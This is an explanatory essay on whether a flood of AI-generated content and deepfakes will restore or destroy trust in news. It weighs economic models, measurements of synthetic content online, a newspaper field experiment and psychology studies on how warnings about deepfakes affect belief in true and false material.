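# Does a flood of synthetic content restore or destroy trust?

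## The argument that fakes will restore trust

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely by generative AI, which is software that makes new material from a prompt. It became cheap and common after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Arguments about trust mostly concern two overlapping kinds. Slop is low-quality synthetic content, true or false, that people make in bulk to win attention or advertising money. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video, sometimes very well made, that shows a real person or event falsely.

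Economists, publishers and security writers disagree about how a flood of synthetic content will affect public trust. The restoration argument is that it will push people toward authentic, verified sources. The collapse argument is that it will make people distrust true and false material alike. The two sides mostly agree about the fakes themselves, but disagree about what readers do after a few fakes have fooled them.

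### Scarcity, filters and gatekeepers

The economists' case for restoration rests on scarcity. Filipe Campante of Johns Hopkins University told an interviewer that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable" (quoted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*). When most free material is roughly reliable, a subscription to a careful newspaper gives readers only a little extra assurance. Once the free material fills with fakes, the same subscription gives them much more, even though the newspaper is no better. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment on readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which the next section examines. In their model, the relative value of a trustworthy source can rise even while trust in news content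 falls, so someone can accept the scarcity argument and still expect people to become less trusting.

In *Will AI Create More Fake News Than It Exposes?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2024) described how the market might change. Free, advertising-funded sites would fill up with fakes, and the best material would move to curated subscription sites that sell themselves mainly on authenticity. Those sites would invest in whatever AI cannot easily copy, including columnists with known personalities, live events, and longer, more complex work. Some of these defenses depended on what AI tools could do in the spring of 2024. Cowen suggested longer videos, for example, because OpenAI's video generator could then manage only about two minutes. The point about columnists is more durable, since many readers want to know what Paul Krugman himself thinks, not just read a program's imitation of his style.

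Publishers and advertising firms have embraced the scarcity argument. Rande Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news*, wrote for a publishers' trade body that AI misinformation can deepen loyalty to trusted news brands even as it undermines trust in media overall. Ed Bristow of the advertising company Adlook, in What's New in Publishing's *The AI 'slop' backlash is good news for premium publishers*, predicted that brands will not want to appear next to slop and will move their spending to where the serious audience goes, though Bristow expects this to take five years or more. Both write for an industry that would profit if they were right. They may still be right, but their agreement adds little to the economists' reasoning.

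Software could also restore trust by sorting content for readers, without any change in their attitudes. Cowen expects detection tools to improve as the fakes do, and readers to use their own AI to find what they like. The best working example is the music streaming service Deezer, whose chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says in the company's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it has the technology to keep track of AI music. Its detector looks for inaudible traces that each music generator leaves in the sound. Deezer then tags the track for listeners and keeps it out of recommendations and editorial playlists. Email spam is the obvious precedent, and the section on earlier floods discusses how far the comparison holds.

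Filters work only while detectors keep up with new fakes. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, said in July 2026 that deepfakes now evade tools he built to spot them. One response is to certify authentic content instead of trying to detect fakes. This relies on provenance, which is checkable information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. Content Credentials are signed provenance records attached to a file under an open standard called C2PA. Watermarks instead identify AI-generated content. The AI tool hides a signal in its output that a matching detector can read.

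In *Why we need new gatekeepers to counter AI slop*, Adam Tinworth, a lecturer in digital journalism, argues that people need to take over the sorting of content again, because slop is breaking the search engines and social networks that displaced newspaper editors. At one point AI images dominated Google's image results for "baby peacock". Tinworth expects a handful of global news brands and many small curators whom readers choose and support, rather than a large-scale return of the old editors. Tinworth also reports the doubts of the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that readers need some skill to tell a junk site from one that only looks like junk. Tinworth concedes that finding these curators would also be a problem.

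### Why saturation might do the opposite

In *If we can't tell what's fake, nothing is real*, written for the security company Bitdefender, Silviu Stahie (2026) argues that trust could collapse. People have so far treated what they see online as genuine unless something looks off. If they can no longer tell what is fake, they may become suspicious by default, and the internet would then lose its role as a shared place for evidence. Stahie is not certain of any of this and expects AI to be part of the remedy.

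Trust can collapse even if nobody believes a fake, because knowing that fakes exist makes people less trusting of everything that resembles them. This also helps people with something to hide. A politician caught on a real recording can claim it was made with AI, and the benefit of falsely dismissing real evidence this way is called the liar's dividend.

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, offers some support for this picture. It covers 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026. The researchers judged that 66 had no potential, or very limited potential, to cause specific consequences such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. Yet they rated 94 of the 112 as substantively misleading, and argued that each of these gave the public one more reason to distrust information. If they are right,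 the harm comes mostly from accumulation. But they inferred that effect from the content without measuring anyone's trust, and they did not present their sample, a snapshot, as representative.

In slides from July 2026, Campante and colleagues suggest that misinformation could reduce what people will pay for news or make trustworthiness worth more. The disagreement is therefore not simply between optimistic economists and pessimistic security writers. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger.

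### Trust that tracks reliability

"Restoring trust" is an ambiguous goal. A society where everyone believed every newspaper, including the fraudulent ones, would have a lot of trust, but some of it would be misplaced. The trust worth restoring is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable a source is.

Researchers measure part of this with discernment, the gap between how often a person believes true items and how often the same person believes false ones. Suppose someone believes 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones, a discernment of 40 points. After a wave of fakes, the figures might drop to 60% and 20%. The gap is still 40 points, but the person now rejects more true stories as well as more false ones. This is generalized cynicism, lower belief in everything without better discernment. Now suppose that trust recovers and the figures rise to 90% and 70%. A survey would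 show higher trust, but discernment has halved to 20 points and the person believes more false stories than before the fakes. Misplaced trust of this kind is a realistic worry. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, reports in *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* that misleading health posts increasingly impersonate real doctors or feature invented AI ones. People who turn away from synthetic content and toward apparent doctors may therefore still be misled.

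A fall in trust is not always a bad sign. Suppose a viewer catches 60% of fake videos and wrongly suspects 20% of real ones. If 5 in every 100 videos are fake, a video this viewer judges to be real has about a 3% chance of being fake. If 50 in every 100 are fake, the chance rises to one in three, even though the viewer is no worse at spotting fakes. The viewer should therefore trust an unsourced clip less than before, but would be mistaken to lose as much trust in a source whose own error rate has not changed.

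### How much synthetic content there is

The arithmetic above depends heavily on how common fakes are, and two figures from October 2026 sound alarming. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-made falsehoods are now nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Farid estimates that half of the content people widely view online is fake. Neither figure is a measured share of what is online. Fact-checkers pick claims that look false and seem to matter, so their caseload reflects the mix of falsehoods and is weak evidence about the mix of content. Farid's figure is an expert's estimate, and "fake" is a looser word than "synthetic".

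In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in samples from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 10%. On .edu and .gov addresses, the 2026 share was still only around 1%.

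The marketing agency Graphite counted only new articles and listicles, and found a higher share than Pew. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, 48% of them were mostly written by AI, and the share has hovered around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The two studies are reasonably consistent, because Pew sampled everything still on the web, much of it old. If about half of new articles continue to be synthetic, the share across the whole web would keep rising. Both figures are far below the 90% of online content that the European police agency Europol forecast in 2022 for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

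Video is harder to count. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) added up the generation counts that six providers disclose and estimated the 2026 output of text-to-video services at 6.2 to 9.5 billion clips. Grok Imagine accounts for about 3.8 billion of these. The total includes clips that only their maker saw, since a user may generate ten versions of a video and post one or none.

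Ranking systems can greatly reduce how much synthetic content people see. On peak days in June 2026, AI-generated tracks were more than half of new uploads to Deezer, at about 90,000 a day, yet they drew only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer attributes this to excluding those tracks from recommendations. It also found that up to 85% of the streams they received in 2025 were fraudulent, so real people's listening may be below half a percent of the total. Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it has reason to present it well. The pattern is similar but milder in search. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that AI had generated 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search in June 2025, and 7% of those in the top position.

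In May 2026 data from *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, the video-software company Kapwing classified 294 of the first 500 videos shown to a new TikTok account (59%) as slop. The same test on YouTube Shorts found 104 of 500 (21%). Each figure comes from a single account with no viewing history, and Search Engine Journal, a marketing trade publication, notes that Kapwing has a commercial interest in the topic. The share also varies by subject. On TikTok's popular tags, Kapwing found 57.4% slop in children's content and 1.3% in fashion. A peer-reviewed screening of more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok, described in Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI slop problem and how marketers can compete*, could identify only 5.3% as AI-made.

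Science Feedback's work comes closest to measuring how much of what people see is both synthetic and misleading. In October 2025 its fact-checkers judged posts on public-interest topics in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, sampling them in proportion to how many people saw them. On TikTok 25% of the posts were misleading, and 24% of the misleading ones contained AI-generated images or video, so roughly 6% of what people saw on those topics was both misleading and at least partly synthetic. On YouTube the figure was about 2%. Most of the misleading material contained no AI imagery, which should temper any theory, hopeful or not, that treats AI as the only source of the problem.

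### What the restoration argument needs

For saturation to leave people with better-placed trust, five things have to happen. The following sections test them.

1. *People notice the flood.* Someone who takes synthetic content for real has no reason to go looking for anything better. Deezer commissioned a survey in which 97% of 9,000 people could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test.
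2. *Their doubt falls mainly on unreliable material.* If it falls just as heavily on genuine reporting and genuine recordings, the result is cynicism, and liars collect their dividend.
3. *They move to reliable sources and do not simply quit.* Reading less news is also a response to not knowing what to believe, and probably an easier one.
4. *They can tell which sources are reliable.* This is Arthur's objection to the gatekeepers, and it is the job that credentials, watermarks and labels are meant to do.
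5. *Those sources are seen and paid.* Prospect magazine reports that chatbots make authoritative sources harder to find, and that news sites' traffic has fallen sharply as Google answers queries with AI summaries. A newspaper can be scarce, valuable and bankrupt.

Losses compound across the five steps. If four in five readers get past each one, only about a third (0.8 to the fifth power) get past them all. Filters spare readers some of the work, since Deezer's tagging can help listeners who notice nothing themselves, but the platform has to be able to tell good material from bad and want to do so.

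## Whether fakes raise demand for trusted news outlets

Scarcity makes a trusted newspaper more valuable only if readers who lose faith in free material look for something better instead of giving up. "The Market for 'Lemons'" (Akerlof, 1970) models the second outcome, using used cars as its example.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), titled after American slang for bad cars, starts from the fact that owners learn from driving a car whether it is bad, while buyers can't tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at one price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so the cars left for sale are worse on average. Buyers then offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

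In Akerlof's worked example, this continues until there is no market left. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because average quality falls with it and the average car is always worth only three-quarters of its price to a buyer.

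Here is an invented example with news stories in place of cars. A true story is worth 10 to a reader, a fake does 5 worth of harm if believed, and reading either takes time worth 4. If a share p of stories are fake and the reader can't tell which, the average story is worth 10(1 − p) − 5p, or 10 − 15p. Reading is worthwhile as long as p is below 0.4. At 30% fakes the reader still gains 1.5 per story. At 40% the gain is zero and the reader stops, although six stories in ten are true and each of those would have given a net gain of 6.

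True stories lose their audience along with the fakes, so the people who report true stories lose income. If some of them leave the business, p rises for the remaining readers. Akerlof likewise argued that the cost of dishonest trade in general includes the honest business it drives away as well as the losses of the people it cheats.

Akerlof also listed remedies, among them guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name works partly because customers can punish poor quality by not coming back. A newspaper's name can work the same way (as, in principle, can the signed credentials that a later section covers). Suppose that one outlet in the example is known for running only 5% fakes. A reader gains 5.25 per story from it. When 10% of stories elsewhere are fake, the reader gains 4.5 per story from those, so the reliable outlet is worth only 0.75 more. At 30% it is worth 3.75 more. From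 40% on, the alternative is to read nothing, and the outlet is worth the full 5.25.

The flood of fakes that makes an anonymous market collapse therefore lets a recognizable outlet sell reliability, provided that readers know which outlet has only 5% fakes and that this share doesn't rise. The second condition is doubtful, because newspapers also receive fake photographs and fake sources.

### When the trusted outlet gets worse too

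Campante and colleagues drop that second assumption. Their model treats each outlet as a noisy signal about the world, with variance measuring how widely its reports scatter around the truth. Readers want accuracy, so demand for an outlet falls as its variance rises. Generative AI adds the same amount of variance, Δ, to every outlet, which by itself would reduce demand for high-quality outlets. But a trustworthy outlet can check what it receives and limit the increase to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Demand for it can then rise even as trust in it falls, because the variance of other outlets has increased more.

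If a trusted outlet has a variance of 1 and a free one has a variance of 2, then with Δ = 2 and α = 0.25, the trusted outlet's variance rises to 1.5 and the free one's to 4. The gap between them widens from 1 to 2.5.

The July 2026 slides give the model in words, and in them readers choose among outlets without the option of dropping news altogether. That option matters a lot, so it is worth adding, with invented numbers. Let an outlet be worth minus its variance to a reader, and let quitting the news be worth −2.5. The trusted outlet also requires a subscription, which some readers hardly mind and others mind a great deal. Say that its burden runs evenly from 0 to 2 across readers. Before AI, the free outlet is worth −2 and the trusted one −1 minus the burden, so the half of readers with a burden below 1 subscribe. With α at 0.25, the split changes like this as the flood grows:

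| Noise added by AI (Δ) | Read the trusted outlet | Read the free outlet | Quit the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 75% |

At first readers move to the trusted outlet, as the restoration argument predicts. Once Δ passes 0.5, the free outlet is worth less to readers than quitting, so its remaining readers must either subscribe to the trusted outlet or read neither. Beyond that point, more noise also makes the trusted outlet slightly worse, and subscribers start to leave. At Δ = 2 it has exactly the readers it began with, and everyone else has quit.

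The turning point depends on how bad it is to go without news. If quitting news were worth −10 instead of −2.5, the trusted outlet would have every reader once Δ passed about 1.3. People who need news for their work are probably closer to −10, while someone who used to skim free headlines on the bus may be closer to −2.5.

The example also differs from the slides on the effect of an equal increase in noise everywhere. Campante and colleagues hold that this lowers demand for quality outlets. In the example it would at first change nothing, because subtracting the same amount from both outlets doesn't change how they compare. A different rule matches their account better. Suppose readers split their time in proportion to each outlet's accuracy, meaning one divided by its variance. The trusted outlet starts with 67% of their time. An equal shock of 2 cuts that to 57%, but if the outlet lets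 through only a quarter of the shock (α = 0.25), its share rises to 73%. Under this rule the trusted outlet gains only if α is below 0.5. Checking that catches a third of the new noise would not be enough, because the outlet would still lose a larger proportion of its accuracy than its rival. Campante and colleagues similarly say that demand grows for outlets that are "sufficiently" trustworthy.

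In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on lowering α. Better outlets spend more, and outlets generally spend more when misinformation increases. When outlets can also set prices, the trustworthy ones charge more and still sell more, while the others have to cut their prices.

### A market without reputations

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, reach a much gloomier result. In their model, producers earn money from visits and can publish truth, lies or a mixture. A share ω of readers can spot lies without effort and ignore them, while the rest can't tell the difference and spend time on both. A lie costs a fraction θ of what a true report costs to make. Producers therefore weigh the larger audience for true reports against the lower cost of lies.

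If new material is equally valuable to readers who can spot lies and readers who can't, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's condition for a market without lies simplifies to ω + θ > 1, where ω is the share of readers who can spot lies and θ is the cost of a lie relative to a true report. Suppose that 60% of readers can spot lies and that a lie costs half as much as a true report. The sum is 1.1, so producers publish only truth. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to a quarter of the cost of a true report, the sum falls to 0.85 and lies appear. Their share of new material is 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ describes how readers' time grows with the amount on offer. With σ at 0.5, the value that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their charts, the share is 75%. It would be zero if a lie cost 40% as much as a true report.

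In this model, scarcity still makes true reports more valuable. If lies become too common, the readers who can spot them concentrate on the few true reports, which then earn more, and some producers switch back to the truth. But this only holds the share of lies at 75% and doesn't return the market to where it was before lies got cheaper. The stock of true information shrinks, and for some parameter values it falls to zero.

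The result differs from Campante and colleagues' mainly because these producers have no reputations. Each is tiny, and what it publishes today has no effect on its profits tomorrow. Readers pay no subscriptions either. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that reputation costs might be an important extension, and cite the field experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung there. Both models are simple enough that their conclusions follow more or less directly from whether producers have reputations, so more theory won't help much. We need evidence on whether actual readers reward a name they trust when they start to worry about fakes.

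### The quiz at Süddeutsche Zeitung

Süddeutsche Zeitung, a center-left paper based in Munich, is Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper and had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works there as a data scientist. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of website visitors by pop-up, to take a short picture quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers.

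A computer randomly assigned participants to one of two quizzes. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated image, and had to pick out the AI-generated one. The control group saw the same real pictures next to the genuine photographs from which the researchers had made the fakes, and had to name the countries where they were taken. Both groups did a picture quiz from the same newspaper and spent about four minutes on it, but only the treatment group learned how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones.

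The treatment group answered 28% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing among the four possible answers (left, right, both or none). The control group answered 88% correctly. In the treatment group, more than a third of participants got all three questions wrong and about 2% got all three right.

The AI quiz made readers more worried about disinformation. The researchers asked them how problematic it is, on a scale from 0 to 6, that anyone can now easily make realistic disinformation. The quiz raised the average answer by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers between people). That is only about 0.2 points, because the average was already 5.6.

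Trust fell, by about 0.05 standard deviations across outlets. These are the separate results on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Outlet | Average trust in the control group | Change after the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

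Süddeutsche Zeitung's loss is equivalent to about one reader in fifty rating it one step lower. It lost less than half as many points as Bild, as the model predicts if α is below 1. But Süddeutsche Zeitung was already near the top of the scale, and TikTok and X were near the bottom, which limits what the point losses can show. Measured in standard deviations, the losses are all about the same size. The table is compatible with the model but is a weak test of it.

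The 2025 working paper by Campante and colleagues reports that trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations, twice the figure in the slides. Both figures probably refer to the same change, standardized differently. In the slides' tables, trust averaged over all the outlets fell by 0.037 points, or about 0.09 standard deviations of that average. Converting each outlet's change to standard deviations before averaging gives between 0.05 and 0.06. The working paper also gives the effect on subscriptions as 1.1%, while the slides give 1.1 percentage points, but the two are almost the same because nearly everyone stays subscribed.

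### What readers did afterwards

The researchers could match the answers of about 6,000 quiz-takers with records of visits and subscriptions. In the three days after the quiz, the treatment group visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more than the control group. They averaged 4.7 visits a day, so this comes to about one extra visit per person every nine days.

The increase didn't last. Campante and colleagues put it at about 0.085 extra visits a day in the first five days, 0.063 in the next five and 0.051 in the five after that, and only the first estimate is clearly different from zero. Price wrote that the increase continued for more than two weeks. The average over the first two weeks is indeed positive, but the effect was shrinking throughout.

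The researchers checked several other explanations for the extra visits. Readers were not coming back to do more surveys, following links from social media, or clicking on more articles about AI. The extra reading was in politics and economics, not sport. It was strongest among people who had previously read little about politics, whose hard-news reading rose by about 8%.

After five months, about 4.1% of the control group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 2.9% of the treatment group. This 1.1-point difference in retention means nearly a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues estimate that this gain from a four-minute quiz would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

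The effect is large, but it involves few people. With about 3,000 readers in each group, the difference is about 37 subscribers who would otherwise have left, with a margin of error from about 8 to 65. Campante and colleagues point out that 80% of experiments in digital markets find no effect, which they think makes the result more impressive. It is also a reason for caution, because when most interventions do nothing, a larger share of the apparent successes will be flukes. The difference grows fairly steadily from the second month to the fifth, which is slightly reassuring, although each month's figure includes cancellations from earlier months.

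The average amount that readers said they would pay fell by less than half a percent, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 1.3%. This is a problem for the scarcity argument, which claims that fakes make trusted news more valuable to readers. Subscribers may simply have named the price they already pay, in which case the question would miss a real change in value. But then the evidence for increased value is only a short-lived rise in visits and a few dozen subscriptions.

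It is also a bit odd that the extra visits had faded within about three weeks, while the gap in cancellations was still widening in the fifth month. The two results are compatible, since people could keep a subscription as a kind of insurance without reading more, but nothing in the experiment shows that they did.

### Staying and switching

The model is about readers who choose between outlets, and the table of invented numbers divides them into those who already subscribe, those who switch, and those who quit. Almost all participants in the experiment already subscribed. Only 1,004 did not, and they were already on the newspaper's website when the pop-up appeared. About half of all participants were over 60, and the average participant rating of trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung was 2.9 out of 3.

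Even among these people, the effect depended on how much they already read. The trial's public preregistration for *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025) listed a comparison of heavy and light readers but did not predict which group would react more. Heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day, added about a quarter of a visit. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, added none, although the quiz had increased worry by 0.31 standard deviations in both groups.

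Light readers visit so rarely that the data can't rule out a rise of a fifth in their visits. But they are the people in the sample most like the general public, and the argument that fakes restore trust depends on worried people turning to a reliable source more often than before. The only group that clearly did so was already reading the paper many times a day.

Readers who found the quiz hard seem to have reacted more strongly. Their visits rose by 2.6% in the first five days, compared with 0.5% among those who found it easier. Price, drawing on the 2025 working paper, puts the figure at 4% for the readers who struggled most and adds that they would pay 3.5% more for a subscription. This fits the idea that people rely on a trusted source when they discover they can't judge for themselves. Campante and colleagues warn, though, that difficulty was not randomly assigned, so people who find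 such a quiz hard may differ in other ways. The gap between the two groups' visits is also within the margin of error.

### Whether a quiz can stand in for a flood

People learned from the quiz that fakes are hard to spot, but it did not expose them to more fakes or change the quality of their other sources. In terms of the model, it raised readers' estimate of Δ a little and left the actual Δ unchanged. That corresponds at best to the top rows of the invented table, where a small increase in noise helps the trusted outlet. Readers would quit only in the lower rows, and a four-minute quiz could hardly move anyone that far.

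The warning also came from the newspaper itself. By showing readers how convincing AI pictures are, the newspaper also showed that it knew about the problem, and some of the extra loyalty may be a response to that. The control quiz accounts for the effects of hearing from the newspaper and enjoying a quiz, but not for the effect of this added reassurance, because the quiz had nothing to do with fakes. Most people will see synthetic content in a feed, without a respected newspaper to explain it.

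Attitudes appeared to have returned to normal a year later. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect of the quiz on concern or on trust in any outlet. The result for concern is fairly strong evidence, since the margin of error excludes an effect as large as the original one. The result for trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung is almost no evidence, because the average score was 2.997 out of 3. Nearly everyone had given the highest mark, so the survey could hardly have detected an effect.

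Average concern in that survey was 5.4 out of 6, slightly below the 5.6 of the year before, although synthetic content had become much more common in between. The samples differ, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, if everyday exposure to synthetic content had the same effect as the quiz, only stronger, one would expect concern to have risen.

### The second trial, and readers elsewhere

A larger trial at the same newspaper could settle some of this. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), an entry in the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials (the AEA RCT Registry), describes a design with about 150,000 subscribers in three equal groups. One group received an email with an article that teaches readers to spot deepfake videos and tests them as they go. Another received an email linking to an unrelated story, and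 the third received no email. The emails went out between 26 September and 1 October 2025. The team originally planned for about 100,000 subscribers and raised the number on 9 October, according to the registry's change log.

The registry entry has no results, and the July 2026 slides cover only the first trial. The second trial should be much more precise. With 50,000 people in each group and cancellations at about 4%, it could reliably detect a difference in retention of about 0.35 points. But the comparison includes everyone who received the email, even those who never opened it. If one in five opened it and the article worked as well as the quiz had, the groups would differ by only about 0.2 points, which the trial could easily miss. So an unclear result would not be strong evidence against the effect.

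The article also differs from the quiz by teaching readers a skill. If they stay subscribed for longer, it may be because they are worried about fakes or just because they are grateful for the advice. Everyone in the trial is already a subscriber, so it will again provide no evidence about people who switch.

Nobody seems to have repeated the newspaper experiment in another country or with another outlet. A related study, *Echoes of Doubt*, examines how far lessons about generative AI help people tell real online news from false. That skill is separate from people's choice of outlets, and the next section covers it.

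People who worry about fakes may not always turn to more accurate outlets. In the model, readers know how accurate each outlet is, but real readers have only their own impression of it. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025) cites research from 2003 in which people who had become skeptical of mainstream news turned to alternative channels. A Süddeutsche Zeitung subscriber who starts to worry about fakes will probably read more of the paper, but someone who thinks the mainstream press is lying and gets the news from a partisan video channel could, by the same reasoning, watch more of that channel. Both would be turning to a source they trust, and a publisher's figures for visits and cancellations would look equally good in either case. Campante and colleagues plan to study next how partisanship and AI misinformation interact, which might show how common the second kind of reader is.

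## Whether doubt about fakes spreads to true material

People who learn how convincing fakes are may judge content more carefully, or they may become cynical about all of it. Surveys would record either response as lower trust, but the argument that synthetic content restores trust depends on the first. Psychologists distinguish the two using signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell true from false separately from how readily they believe what they see.

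### Two ways to believe less

Suppose each story seems more or less plausible to a reader. True stories seem more plausible on average, but some false stories seem more plausible than some true ones, so the reader sets a threshold and believes any story above it. The distance in plausibility between the average true story and the average false one, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reader can tell them apart. The position of the threshold is called c. A c of zero is neutral, a positive c means the reader leans toward doubt, and a negative c means the reader leans toward belief.

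Both numbers come from H, the share of true items that the person believes, and F, the share of false items that the person believes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Here are three invented readers:

| Reader | True stories believed (H) | False stories believed (F) | d′ | c | Mistakes per 100 stories if 10 are false | Mistakes per 100 stories if 50 are false |
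|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 22 | 30 |
| Sorts better | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 | 24.5 | 22.5 |
| Turns cynical | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 | 38 | 30 |

An experiment that shows people only fakes can't distinguish the better sorter from the cynic, because both believe equally few false stories. They differ in their belief in true stories, which has fallen by 5 points for the better sorter and by 20 for the cynic, who is no better than before at telling true stories from false ones.

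The gap between H and F usually moves in the same direction as d′, but it can change when d′ does not. Someone who believes 90% of true stories and 57% of false ones also has a d′ of 1.10. If this person becomes warier and believes only 71% and 29%, the gap grows from 33 points to 42, although only the threshold has moved. A warning can therefore seem to have made people better at telling true stories from false ones when it only made them more suspicious.

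The last two columns count mistakes of both kinds. When only 10 stories in 100 are false, even the better sorter makes slightly more mistakes than the trusting reader, because 90 true stories offer so many chances to reject one wrongly. Better sorting of this kind pays off once more than a fifth of stories are false, and cynicism once more than half are. (This treats the two mistakes as equally bad. They aren't if the story is an urgent request for a bank transfer.)

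### How people judged news before the flood

People were already fairly good at this, and already a little too doubtful. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 publications in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. The average rating of true news was 1.12 standard deviations above that of false news, a large difference. (This is close to the d′ in the table by coincidence. It comes from average ratings and not from shares believed, so the two numbers aren't interchangeable.)

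Participants also made bigger errors on true news than on false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 1, true news received an average raw rating of 0.60 and false news 0.36. Perfect ratings would have been 1 and 0, so the average error was 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings for about 42,000 participants, of whom 59% leaned toward doubt and 35% toward belief.

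Much of the doubt was political. People showed no clear bias against news that favored their own side, but a substantial bias (0.58 standard deviations) against news that favored the other side. They distinguished true from false news about equally well in both cases. So before AI fakes became common, people already doubted unwelcome stories more than unreliable ones.

The tendency toward doubt may depend on which false stories the researchers picked. Nearly all the experiments used falsehoods that fact-checkers had already caught. For three American research papers, with 10,170 participants, researchers automatically collected recent headlines from news outlets. Those participants were worse at telling true from false and erred toward belief. Fact-checkers probably pick the more blatant falsehoods, which would make participants look more discerning. Pfänder and Altay also note that asking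 people to rate accuracy may make them more careful than they would be when scrolling.

### What warnings do

Warnings are a common way of making people think about fakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments with American participants in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip about computer programs that can convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

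Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the clip was a fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference is within the margin of error, so the warning did not clearly increase suspicion of the real video more than of the deepfake, but it didn't help people tell them apart. In the terms of the table, it shifted c and left d′ unchanged.

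The second experiment used a real clip from 2002, in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose. The 1,925 participants all knew that Romney was a Republican, so the clip could easily have struck them as fake. With the warning above the clip, 34.6% agreed that it was fake, compared with 24.2% without the warning. The share who correctly answered that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion was 14 percentage points lower with the warning.

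These effects are sizable, but a warning directly above a clip is an odd test of whether doubt spreads, because a sensible viewer might take it as a hint about that clip. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people normally hear about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see any suspicious video.

The experiment in *Echoes of Doubt* comes closer to that situation because the lesson was separate from the items people judged. In November 2023, 897 Canadian adults watched either no video or one of two videos, each about two minutes long. One showed how to use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. The other showed how to use them to make a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. Everyone then saw eight news items, four real and four made with AI, and judged whether each event had happened.

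People who had watched the Putin video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake, which is about 4 percentage points for someone who would otherwise be equally likely to call it real or fake. The increase was about the same for real items as for fake ones, and d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, was 0.14 in this group and 0.12 in the group without a video. The harmless potato video may have had a similar effect, since its result lies between the other two and isn't clearly different from either.

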